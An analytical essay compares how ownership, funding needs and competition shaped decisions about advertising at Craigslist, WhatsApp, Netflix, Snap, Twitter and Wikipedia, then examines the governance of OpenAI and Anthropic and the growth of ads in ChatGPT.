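Apart from its owners' aims, Craigslist differs from Google mainly in cost. It had about 34 employees in 2010 and worked from an old house. Newmark thinks other websites deteriorated because competition drove them to take venture capital, and the investors then demanded as much revenue as possible. Craigslist could avoid venture capital because a page of text notices is cheap to run. Nobody knows whether Newmark would have refused ads if he had needed to pay for a search engine.

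### WhatsApp before and after its sale

WhatsApp's founders disliked ads at least as much as Newmark did, but they sold their company. Jan Koum and Brian Acton had spent a combined 20 years at Yahoo before they launched the messaging app in 2009. In a 2012 post explaining their objections, Koum complained that companies selling ads have many of their engineers spend their days collecting and sorting personal data (reprinted in Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message*, 2014; passage quoted by Gruber, 2025). WhatsApp instead charged $1 a year after a free first year, according to Fortune (2025).

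WhatsApp also had little need for money. When Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in February 2014, it had 450 million users and only a few dozen employees, and it had spent none of the money from its one investor, Sequoia Capital, according to TechCentral's *WhatsApp founders hated ads*. Sequoia said in *WhatsApp Milestone* that Facebook had assured the founders the app would remain free of ads. A month later Koum promised users that WhatsApp's values would not change, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp reiterates Facebook purchase will not affect user privacy* (2014). But the founders had given up the votes they could have used to enforce these promises. Koum joined Facebook's board, though Zuckerberg had enough votes to replace him.

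In January 2016 WhatsApp dropped its fee. It had nearly a billion users, and many had no bank card, according to Fortune (2016). Even if a billion people had paid $1 a year, WhatsApp would have needed 19 years to bring in the $19 billion Facebook paid for it, before costs. Acton suggested charging tiny amounts per message after a free allowance, but Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, replied, "It won't scale", according to Privacy International's *WhatsApp founder deletes Facebook and tries to atone*. Acton left in 2017, giving up $850 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *WhatsApp Co-Founder Talks Selling 'Users' Privacy' to Facebook*, and Koum left in 2018.

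Facebook planned to put ads in WhatsApp's Status feature, which shows photos and videos that disappear, but shelved the plan, the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2020. Meta announced ads in Status on June 16, 2025. They appear in the Updates tab, separate from private chats. Meta chooses the ads using people's location and language, the channels they follow and data from any linked Facebook or Instagram account, according to PPC Land.

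Of these comparisons, WhatsApp comes closest to isolating one cause, because the app stayed much the same while its owner changed. It supports the view that control matters, though the timing is less convincing. The ads came eleven years after the sale and seven years after Koum left, so his departure did not immediately remove the last obstacle. Meta may have wanted people to be firmly attached to the app first, as it did with other services. It also already had some revenue from WhatsApp's tools for businesses to message customers, which analysts estimated had brought in between $500 million and $1 billion, according to The Express Tribune's *WhatsApp ads are coming*.

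The founders also chose to sell WhatsApp to a company that made its money from advertising, and no investor is known to have forced them to. Their objections to advertising were sincere enough for Acton to give up a fortune, but the sale let an owner who did not share them decide WhatsApp's future.

### Why Netflix changed its mind in 2022

Netflix had a good alternative to ads because its viewers already paid. No founder held a majority of the votes, and Reed Hastings, its co-founder and co-chief executive, owned only a small part of the company. In July 2019 Netflix told shareholders that it expected to build a more valuable business in the long run by staying out of advertising. This was a judgment about profit, so if conditions changed, Netflix could reverse it without giving up a principle.

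Three conditions changed within months. On January 21, 2022, Netflix's shares fell 22% after it forecast weak subscriber growth. On March 4, Disney announced a cheaper version of its streaming service with ads. On April 19, Netflix reported its first subscriber loss in more than a decade and forecast that it would lose two million more in the second quarter. Hastings said the same day that Netflix was now open to a cheaper plan with ads. The shares fell 35% the next day, too late to have caused his change of mind, but the company had already lost about half its market value since November.

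Slowing growth explains the timing best. Suppose a streaming service that charges $15 a month introduces a $7 plan that also brings in $5 of advertising per subscriber, or $12 in all. Each subscriber who switches costs the service $3, and each new subscriber who would not have paid full price adds $12. The plan raises revenue if it attracts more than one such newcomer for every four subscribers who switch. A fast-growing service has reason to worry that most people on the cheaper plan would have paid $15 anyway, but that risk is smaller once growth at full price has stopped.

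Competition probably contributed to Netflix's move to advertising, since people could leave for other services and Disney was about to offer a cheaper plan with ads. The evidence for investor pressure is weaker. Netflix was profitable and no longer needed to borrow for its daily operations. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman had bought more than $1 billion of its shares in January and sold them all the day after Hastings spoke. He thought the new plan was sensible but said it made Netflix's future too hard to predict. Still, the share price had halved, so managers could tell that investors wanted growth even without a shareholder saying so.

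Netflix launched its ad-supported plan in November 2022. In 2025 ads brought in a little over $1.5 billion of its roughly $45 billion in revenue. Viewers can still pay more to avoid ads, so adding them did not make Netflix dependent on advertisers.

### Snap and Twitter

Snap and Twitter had almost opposite voting structures, yet both relied on ads. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, sold shares with no votes when it went public in March 2017, and its founders, Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy, kept nearly complete control. Twitter listed in 2013 with a single class of shares, so other shareholders could outvote its founders.

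Founder control did not keep Snap from depending on advertising, which brought in about 96% of its revenue in 2016. Twitter, which had no controlling founder, got 86% of its revenue from ads in 2019. Twitter started selling ads in 2010 and Snap in 2014, both before going public, so public shareholders cannot have been the original reason. Venture capitalists had funded both companies, and neither had another large source of revenue.

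Snap's founders had some reservations about advertising. When the first ads appeared, the company said it wanted them to be fun and informative, as ads had been before they became "creepy and targeted". In January 2017, shortly before its stock market listing, Snap agreed to target ads using data from Oracle on what people bought in shops. It had lost more than $500 million in 2016 on revenue of about $400 million. The founders could outvote the other shareholders, but they still needed investors' money, and more valuable ads would help them raise it.

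Twitter shows more directly what shareholders with votes can do. In early 2020 Elliott Management, an activist fund that buys shares to press for changes, bought about 4% of the company and tried to remove its chief executive, Jack Dorsey. Dorsey stayed, but in March Twitter gave Elliott a board seat and agreed to buy back $2 billion of its own shares. It also set goals to grow revenue faster and gain a larger share of the digital advertising market. A year later it aimed to double its annual revenue by 2023.

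Twitter's advertising revenue then rose by about 40% in 2021. Elliott clearly affected Twitter's targets, but the growth may have happened without investor pressure. As advertisers recovered from the pandemic that year, Snap's revenue rose 64% and Meta's advertising revenue rose 37%, though no activist could threaten either company.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, took it off the stock market and later renamed it X. Revenue at its British arm fell from $282.9 million in 2022 to $39.8 million in 2024, a drop of 86%. According to Fortune (2026), the company said large advertisers had cut spending because they were worried about their reputations and how X moderated posts. Musk had the power to reduce advertising, but here the advertisers pulled back, so a fall in advertising revenue is not always a sign of restraint by the company.

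### Wikipedia without shareholders

Wikipedia has neither shareholders nor ads. Bomis, an internet company that sold advertising, paid for the encyclopedia when it began in 2001. In February 2002 the co-founder Larry Sanger mentioned that ads might help pay for the project, and many contributors to the Spanish edition left to start their own encyclopedia. Wikipedia's license allowed them to copy the text. Since 2003 a nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation, has run the site, mostly on donations.

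Volunteers write the articles, so the Wikimedia Foundation's costs are low for a site of Wikipedia's size. It took in about $185 million in the year to June 2024, an amount that Google's advertising business earned in less than six hours in 2025. But Google's total costs in 2001 were $75.5 million. Donations could conceivably fund a search engine of that size today, and it would be close to the academic search engine that Brin and Page called for in 1998. However, Wikimedia needed many years and a worldwide audience to attract so much money, and Google already had staff to pay in 2001.

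Wikipedia's contributors also had power that users of Google and Facebook lacked. They could leave as a group and take copies of their work with them, which could damage the site much more than losing a few annoyed readers. As a nonprofit, Wikipedia had no shareholders who might want ads, and the risk of losing its contributors gave it another reason to refuse them.

### What the comparison supports

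| Company | Control | Funding need | Revenue besides third-party ads | Main rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | Newmark and Buckmaster, with most of the shares | Very low | Fees for some listings | Kijiji, later OfferUp and Mercari | No banner ads, but more listing fees over time |
| WhatsApp before its sale | Founders | Very low | $1 annual fee | Other messaging apps | No ads |
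| WhatsApp under Facebook | Zuckerberg | Covered by Facebook | Annual fee until 2016, then business messaging | Other messaging apps | Ads from 2025 |
| Netflix | Shareholders with equal votes per share | Low by 2022 | Subscriptions | Disney and other streaming services | Optional cheaper plan with ads from 2022 |
| Snap | Founders, with nearly all the votes | High | Very little at first | Facebook and Instagram | Ads from 2014 |
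| Twitter before Musk | Shareholders with equal votes per share | High in its early years | Sales of data | Facebook and Snapchat | Ads from 2010 |
| Wikipedia | Nonprofit foundation | Low | Donations | Few close substitutes | No ads |

In these cases, a company's need for money and its other sources of revenue predict its reliance on ads better than voting control does. Snap's founders had more control than Newmark had at Craigslist, but Snap had large losses and little to sell besides ads. Netflix had no controlling founder and still avoided ads for years because its subscribers paid.

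Seven companies are too few to show how often this happens. Even if each of the four possible causes in the table could only be present or absent, there would be 16 combinations, and most do not appear. The companies are also famous partly because they succeeded. Sites that refused ads and ran out of money are missing, which makes refusal look safer than it was. The cases can still disprove general claims. Craigslist disproves the claim that every company will take as much revenue as it can, and Snap disproves the claim that founders with enough votes will keep a company from depending on ads.

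How much money a company needs may itself depend on what its founders want. Craigslist needed little partly because Newmark chose to keep it small, while Spiegel and Murphy chose to expand Snap quickly, which is part of why it needed a lot. A founder who wants to avoid ads may therefore have to limit the company's costs long before anyone proposes selling ads.

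## Who can decide how an AI lab makes money?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began more like Wikipedia than Google. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It had no shareholders, and its directors owed their legal duties to its charitable purpose of developing AI for the public's benefit. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, only the directors and the state attorney general could sue to enforce those duties, not donors.

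AI research costs much more than running an encyclopedia written by volunteers. By 2019 OpenAI had received only about a tenth of the $1 billion its backers had pledged, so it turned to investors.

### OpenAI's capped profits

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to employees. Investors agreed to limit their profits to at most 100 times what they put in. At that limit, someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. OpenAI advised investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

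The cap was less strict than it sounds. Microsoft invested about $13 billion, so a cap of 100 times its investment would be $1.3 trillion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that OpenAI would have had to become one of the world's largest companies before such a cap reduced Microsoft's profits.

### Altman's removal and return

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote. But nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and could have let them continue their work. Many employees also stood to make money from a share sale OpenAI had been discussing, which would have valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned four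 days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The dispute also wasn't about how OpenAI should earn money, so it is weak evidence of how the board would have handled that question. But it shows that a board with complete legal control may be unable to use it against people the company can't replace. Nobody can tell how many employees signed out of loyalty to Altman and how many signed to protect their shares.

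### The foundation's powers since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Ordinary shares replaced stakes with capped profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company.

The foundation controls OpenAI regardless of the size of its stake. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

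Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that this protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

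The committee's special powers cover safety and security, so it could not normally use them to reject a price, a subscription plan or an advertising program. Altman and his managers make those decisions, and the company's board supervises them. The foundation could replace that board if it disliked how OpenAI made money, but the foundation's own board has mostly the same members.

### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

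In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic is also a PBC, and its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The table shows how Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of stock, according to the prospectus it filed that October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
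| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

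Anthropic's single Class F share protects its founders' control better than Zuckerberg's shares protect his. He could lose his majority if Meta issued enough new voting shares. Anthropic can sell as much stock as investors will buy without weakening its founders' control, because the Class F share always carries about 0.4% more votes than all other shareholders have combined.

Anthropic's seven founders hold a much larger share of the votes than of the company's stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. These figures imply that the founders together own roughly 10%. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their shares, after which they would own about 2%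 of the company but still hold 50.1% of the general votes.

The founders have to act together to use these votes. If a majority can't agree, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, so outside investors could decide the result. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic will then stagger its board, as Craigslist did, with three-year terms for directors.

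### What the trust controls

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

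The trust can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders normally decide the other three seats through their Class F share. If the trust's four directors agreed, they could outvote the rest of the board on any business decision, including whether to sell ads. But the trustees can't make that decision themselves, because they have no authority over daily management and strategy under the prospectus, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes. They have to work mainly through the directors they choose.

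The trustees also have to fill the trust's board seats. The trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but in early October 2026 one of its four seats was vacant, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

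The trust has a more direct role in safety. Anthropic's policy normally lets the chief executive and another senior manager decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' AI already creating similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the assessment.

### Could founders and employees overrule the trust?

The trust has never been completely secure. Lawyers who helped design it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders, and the required majority was to rise over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that outsiders could not judge the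 rule without knowing how large that majority had to be. Amazon and Google might have owned enough shares to help reach it easily.

Amazon and Google now hold Class N shares, which have no general votes, so that danger looks smaller. But the founders may have gained a way to overrule the trust themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that they can do so if the employees join them.

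The cover of the prospectus supports part of this claim. According to the cover, the founders hold a majority of the general votes, and employees hold a class of stock that has no financial value and so must exist only for voting. But the cover does not say which "limited matters" employees vote on, whether they can overrule the trust, or what majority they would need. Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections, which could include the trust's powers. It is therefore plausible that employees have a deciding vote on changes to the trust, but the cover alone does not establish it.

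If Mowshowitz is right, the employees' vote could protect the trust as well as threaten it, because the founders could not overrule the trust on their own. How much it protects the trust depends on what employees want. At OpenAI in 2023, employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

### What the law requires and who can sue

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The law does not specify how much weight each of the three should get. Courts usually accept the decisions of directors who took care and had no conflict of interest.

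A PBC's directors can therefore openly choose to earn less. That freedom might have helped Craigslist's directors defend their poison pill. But the law would also let a PBC's directors decide that selling ads serves its public purpose by paying for research. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that a PBC's directors can consider other people's interests but aren't directly accountable to those people.

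Users cannot sue a PBC for failing to balance these interests. Shareholders can if they own at least 2% of the company. If it is publicly traded, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's listing, a 2% stake would have cost $30 billion, so going public made it far easier for a shareholder to qualify. But few shareholders have a financial reason to sue a company for making too much money, and there have been very few public lawsuits of this kind.

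Outside investors find it harder to enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust. To sue, they must have held 10% of the relevant voting shares, which exclude the founders' special share, for a year and must keep them throughout the case, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The company, the voting trustees and the founders' group can also sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but have little reason to sue trustees who allow dangerous, profitable behavior.

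OpenAI's foundation answers to a state attorney general, who can enforce a charity's purpose without owning shares or caring about their price. Whether the attorney general does so depends on politics and on how much the office knows about the company.

### Who supplies the money

A lab's funders can influence it without any votes. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon, another large investor, has agreed to keep its stake at or below 12%. Broadcom's notes help Anthropic pay for chips, and their interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. If Anthropic owed the full $42 billion for five years at 9% interest, the debt would grow to about $65 billion.

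Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. The stock market listing raised $81.3 billion and a private share sale another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Even if Anthropic received all of that money, about $560 billion would have to come from customers, lenders or more investors. This makes it harder for the trust's directors to turn down revenue, though it isn't a sign of immediate trouble, since the payments presumably stretch over years and Anthropic's business generated cash in the first half of 2026.

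Sharma suggests that before each launch, boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay, including computing bills and promises to customers. The same calculation would help a board decide whether to refuse ads or any other source of income, because it may have the right to refuse money that the lab can't afford to lose.

### Compared with Google, Meta and xAI

Formal rules limit leaders much more tightly at Anthropic and OpenAI than at Alphabet and Meta. Page and Brin have enough votes to elect Alphabet's whole board, and Zuckerberg has enough to elect Meta's. Anthropic's founders can normally fill only three of seven seats, and OpenAI's managers have no formal right to choose any of the directors who supervise them.

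Musk's AI company, xAI, is closer to Meta. It started as a PBC but had given up that status by May 2024, and in February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX has a dual-class share structure that gives Musk significant voting power, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. There is no foundation or trust between Musk and the directors.

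### The argument that missions drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used "amoral drift" to describe how public companies tend to abandon social aims over time, even when many shareholders support those aims. Suppose a company has a million shareholders with one share each, worth $100. A buyer who plans to increase profits by polluting offers $110 a share. Each shareholder would give up $15 to prevent the pollution, so if they decided together they would refuse. But one share will almost never determine the outcome, so each shareholder takes the extra $10. Directors who want to avoid such a takeover may make the company pollute before a buyer does.

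Hart and Zingales suggested takeover defenses such as shares with extra votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. Anthropic and OpenAI have used versions of these, and no buyer could now take over either company without the consent of those who control it.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI labs limited shareholders' power but left themselves open to pressure from employees and suppliers, to whom they gave large financial stakes. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". Few people can do top AI research, and few companies can supply enough computing power, so a lab can't easily replace either group. If they want higher profits, they can threaten to leave, whatever the charter says. On this argument, OpenAI's board had to reinstate Altman after firing him in 2023 because it had no power over the employees or Microsoft.

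The argument explains that crisis well, but the power to leave does not always favor profit. Wikipedia's Spanish contributors used it to protest against ads. AI researchers who cared enough about a mission could do the same, and a lab would have to listen because they are hard to replace. The effect depends on what employees want and whether they agree. Large stakes in the company give them a reason to want higher profits, but they may have other reasons for choosing where to work.

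OpenAI's 2025 restructuring also does not fit the theory well. In December 2024, OpenAI promised its nonprofit only a "significant" stake in the business, but in the final agreement the nonprofit kept the power to appoint every director. If OpenAI had simply been putting money ahead of its mission, the nonprofit should have lost more. But attorneys general had to approve the deal, so it is better evidence that governments can slow the drift toward profit than that a charter can.

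Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think the people who guard a company's mission can also have too much power. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes their main example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board decided to end the license of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent.

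Fried thinks OpenAI's board also achieved the opposite of what it wanted. Altman stayed, while directors and researchers who worried about safety left. Fried preferred Anthropic's structure before its listing because investors could dissolve the trust, so he expected the trustees to avoid decisions that investors would not tolerate. That caution might preserve the trust, but it would make the trustees less likely to defend an unpopular and costly refusal. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have tried such guardians, too few to tell whether the structure itself causes these failures.

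Foundation ownership has a more encouraging record in Europe, where it is common. Research reviewed in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds that foundation-owned companies there have been fairly profitable and seem to benefit society. They resist pressure for profit better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers. OpenAI lacks much of that protection because the same people sit on the boards of its foundation and its company. Most of these European companies also need far less outside money than an AI lab does.

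### Was OpenAI in 2019 like Google in 2000?

OpenAI's 2019 restructuring looks like a repeat of Google's turn to advertising. Both organizations had idealistic founders and changed course when their original source of money (licensing for Google, donations for OpenAI) fell short.

The comparison between Google and OpenAI is weaker if it means that investors forced the change. Google's venture capitalists already had two board seats and a large stake when it began selling ads, but OpenAI had no shareholders to demand profits before 2019. It was short of money because its donors had given less than they promised and its leaders wanted to do very expensive research. The two companies are similar in that both needed money, which also explains Google's first ads better than the crash does.

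Google raised money by selling ads, while OpenAI raised it from investors by giving them a claim on future profits. OpenAI's 2019 decision is therefore closer to Google's June 1999 funding round than to Google's launch of ads. Google soon became profitable, while OpenAI took billions from Microsoft and had to change its structure again in 2025. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI never had a free choice of structure after choosing to be a nonprofit, because each time it needed funds it had to work within its earlier commitments.

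Google and OpenAI were more alike in how they paid their staff. Both paid partly in shares, so Dischler could appeal to employees' financial interest when he needed the Chrome team's help in 2019, and OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back in 2023.

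## Why have some AI companies sold advertising and others refused?

OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT, while Anthropic has never sold ads. Protection from shareholders' votes can't explain the difference, because outside investors can't take control of either company by voting. The companies differ much more in how much money they lose, who pays them and how many people use their products for free.

### How OpenAI came to sell ads

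At Harvard University in May 2024, Altman called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a "last resort" for OpenAI. He liked that people paid for ChatGPT and that they knew advertisers had not influenced its answers. That December, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the Financial Times that the company was considering ads, then clarified that it had no active plans to sell them. In August 2025, Fidji Simo, who had once run the Facebook app, took charge of OpenAI's consumer products.

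Competition briefly delayed OpenAI's ads. In early December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that he postponed several other projects, including advertising. OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026 and began testing ads in the United States on February 9.

Whether ads were a last resort for OpenAI depends on what Altman meant by the phrase. The company had subscribers, business customers and willing investors, who put in $122 billion in March. But it had also committed to spend more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, while its reported revenue was running at $20 billion a year, according to Search Engine Land. At that rate, the commitments equaled at least 70 years of revenue. OpenAI could have continued without ads in early 2026, but it needed much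 more income within a few years.

Like Google, which sold its first ads before the dot-com crash, OpenAI started selling ads while it could raise money easily. Both companies were spending more than their existing businesses could support, and no investor is known to have demanded ads from either.

### The limits on ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI set out its rules for advertising in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Only adults on the free plan or Go, the cheapest subscription, would see ads. People on the free plan could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day. OpenAI would label the ads and keep them apart from ChatGPT's answers, which advertisers could not influence. It would show no ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Advertisers would learn how many people saw or clicked on their ads but would not see anyone's chats. OpenAI had also said in January that it would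 not optimize ChatGPT for the time people spend on it.

These rules leave OpenAI plenty of room to intensify its advertising. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI promised always to offer a plan without ads but left open the possibility of adding them to more of its paid plans. It set no limit on how many ads it could show. OpenAI keeps chats from advertisers, but from the start its own ad system could choose ads using the current conversation and, unless the user switched this off, past chats and earlier responses to ads. By Crain's account, Google sold ads for nine years before it offered targeting by browsing history.

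The promise about answers is the hardest for outsiders to check. ChatGPT's answers vary between people, so a small bias would be difficult to notice, as Brin and Page warned about search engines in 1998. Ads could also affect answers without any advertiser asking for it. Suppose OpenAI tested two styles of answer and found that people clicked on more ads after the longer one. Choosing the longer style would raise revenue even if the answers mentioned no products. OpenAI says it optimizes answers only for what is most helpful, which would rule this out, but keeping that promise depends on how its staff choose between versions.

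OpenAI's ad system developed quickly. In May the company introduced an Ads Manager that let American businesses buy ads without a salesperson, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). It also introduced bidding by the click at the same time. OpenAI took three months to get from its first ads to payment per click, compared with about two years for Google.

By the end of August, most advertisers paid by the click or let OpenAI's system adjust their bids to get results such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Many had installed a pixel, code that reports what visitors do on the advertiser's own website. OpenAI also offered custom audiences, which on other ad platforms usually let a business aim ads at a list of people it already knows. In February it had promised guardrails against narrow targeting. Custom audiences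 are compatible with that promise if OpenAI requires large enough lists, but advertisers can now target ads much better than they could at launch. OpenAI also plans to try "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users, which in advertising usually means ads that look more like their surroundings.

### From $1 billion to $3 billion

ChatGPT's advertising reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after the ads launched. That figure scales recent revenue up to a full year, so it does not mean that OpenAI had earned $1 billion from ads. Google's advertising revenue for all of 2003, its fourth year of selling ads, was $917 million. But OpenAI started with hundreds of millions of users and a developed market for online ads, while Google had to build up both. Battelle (2026) concludes in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* that OpenAI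 is not really repeating Google and Facebook's history, although Altman seems to hope to repeat it.

OpenAI offered ads in over 40 countries by the end of August and listed 63 by September 24, according to *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI later raised the total to 83. Over the same months, its advertisers increased from 20,000 to more than 100,000, according to *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* (The Information).

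In early December, Friar said that the run rate had been $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a large online sale on November 30. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the second figure may reflect a holiday peak. If OpenAI based it on a single week, for example, an extra $19 million of ads that week would have added $1 billion to the run rate. The $2 billion figure is probably a better guide to the normal pace.

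Part of the increase came from more intensive advertising. In August OpenAI had just over a billion weekly users, so its ads earned about $1 per user a year. By December it had 1.2 billion, and at $2 billion a year its ads earned about $1.67 per user, or $2.50 at the holiday pace. Some of that rise came from showing ads in countries that previously had none, rather than showing more ads to each person. ChatGPT's advertising is still light compared with Facebook's, which was already earning about $7.60 a year per monthly user in late 2013.

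It is also unclear whether the ads work well. Several days before the August announcement, people at advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they weren't getting good results from the ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI's own example was an online retailer that made three dollars of sales for every dollar it spent on ads. The retailer gains 20 cents per dollar of ads if it keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, but loses 10 cents if it keeps 30. Advertisers trying something new may also stop after a few months, so their growing number doesn't yet show that they will stay.

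### Do people leave when ads appear?

On March 26, 45 days after launching ads, OpenAI reported that few people dismissed them and that they had not affected its measures of consumer trust. In August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had stayed strong as it expanded ads to more countries. The number of weekly users also kept rising.

This is encouraging for OpenAI but weak evidence that ads do no harm, because ChatGPT might have grown faster without them. A good test would compare people who see ads with similar people who don't, as Facebook does with the small group it shields from ads. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. Any loss could also grow over time. If ads reduced ChatGPT's use by 0.5% in the first month and the effect later tripled, as it did at Pandora, the eventual loss would be 1.5%, which is still small. A low dismissal rate doesn't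 mean that people like the ads, since they may have learned to ignore them.

Data from February 2026 offer limited evidence that people are moving toward a chatbot without ads. Anthropic ran commercials around the Super Bowl that made fun of ads in AI chats. Claude's daily users rose 11% afterward, compared with about 3% for ChatGPT, according to the bank BNP Paribas. The new users were responding to a funny commercial or to the idea of ads in ChatGPT, since OpenAI didn't begin showing ads until the day after the game. Claude also had fewer users than ChatGPT, so it needed fewer new people to grow by 11%.

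OpenAI could learn a lot from which option free users pick when they can choose between ads and fewer messages. If most choose ads, then most mind ads less than running out of messages. They might still trust ChatGPT less than before, because people can keep using a service they trust less.

### What OpenAI needs the money for

OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on costs of $34 billion in 2025, before it sold any ads, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI shows $34B costs and $20.92B operating losses in 2025*. Those figures imply revenue of about $13 billion, so the $20 billion that OpenAI reported for 2025 must be the annualized rate it had reached by the end of the year.

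OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in 2026 and then stalled. Sacra, a research firm, puts it at $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, with more than half coming from businesses. At the end of November, annualized revenue was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that insiders blamed the disappointing reception of its GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter was $13.5 billion.

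Even at $3 billion a year, advertising brings in $750 million a quarter, about an eighteenth of OpenAI's quarterly loss, before the cost of running the ads. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. With 1.2 billion users, it would need another $37.50 a year from each to cover that. ChatGPT's ads earn a small fraction of this amount, but Meta earned roughly $55 from each daily user in 2025. Ads therefore appeal to OpenAI mostly because of what they might earn later.

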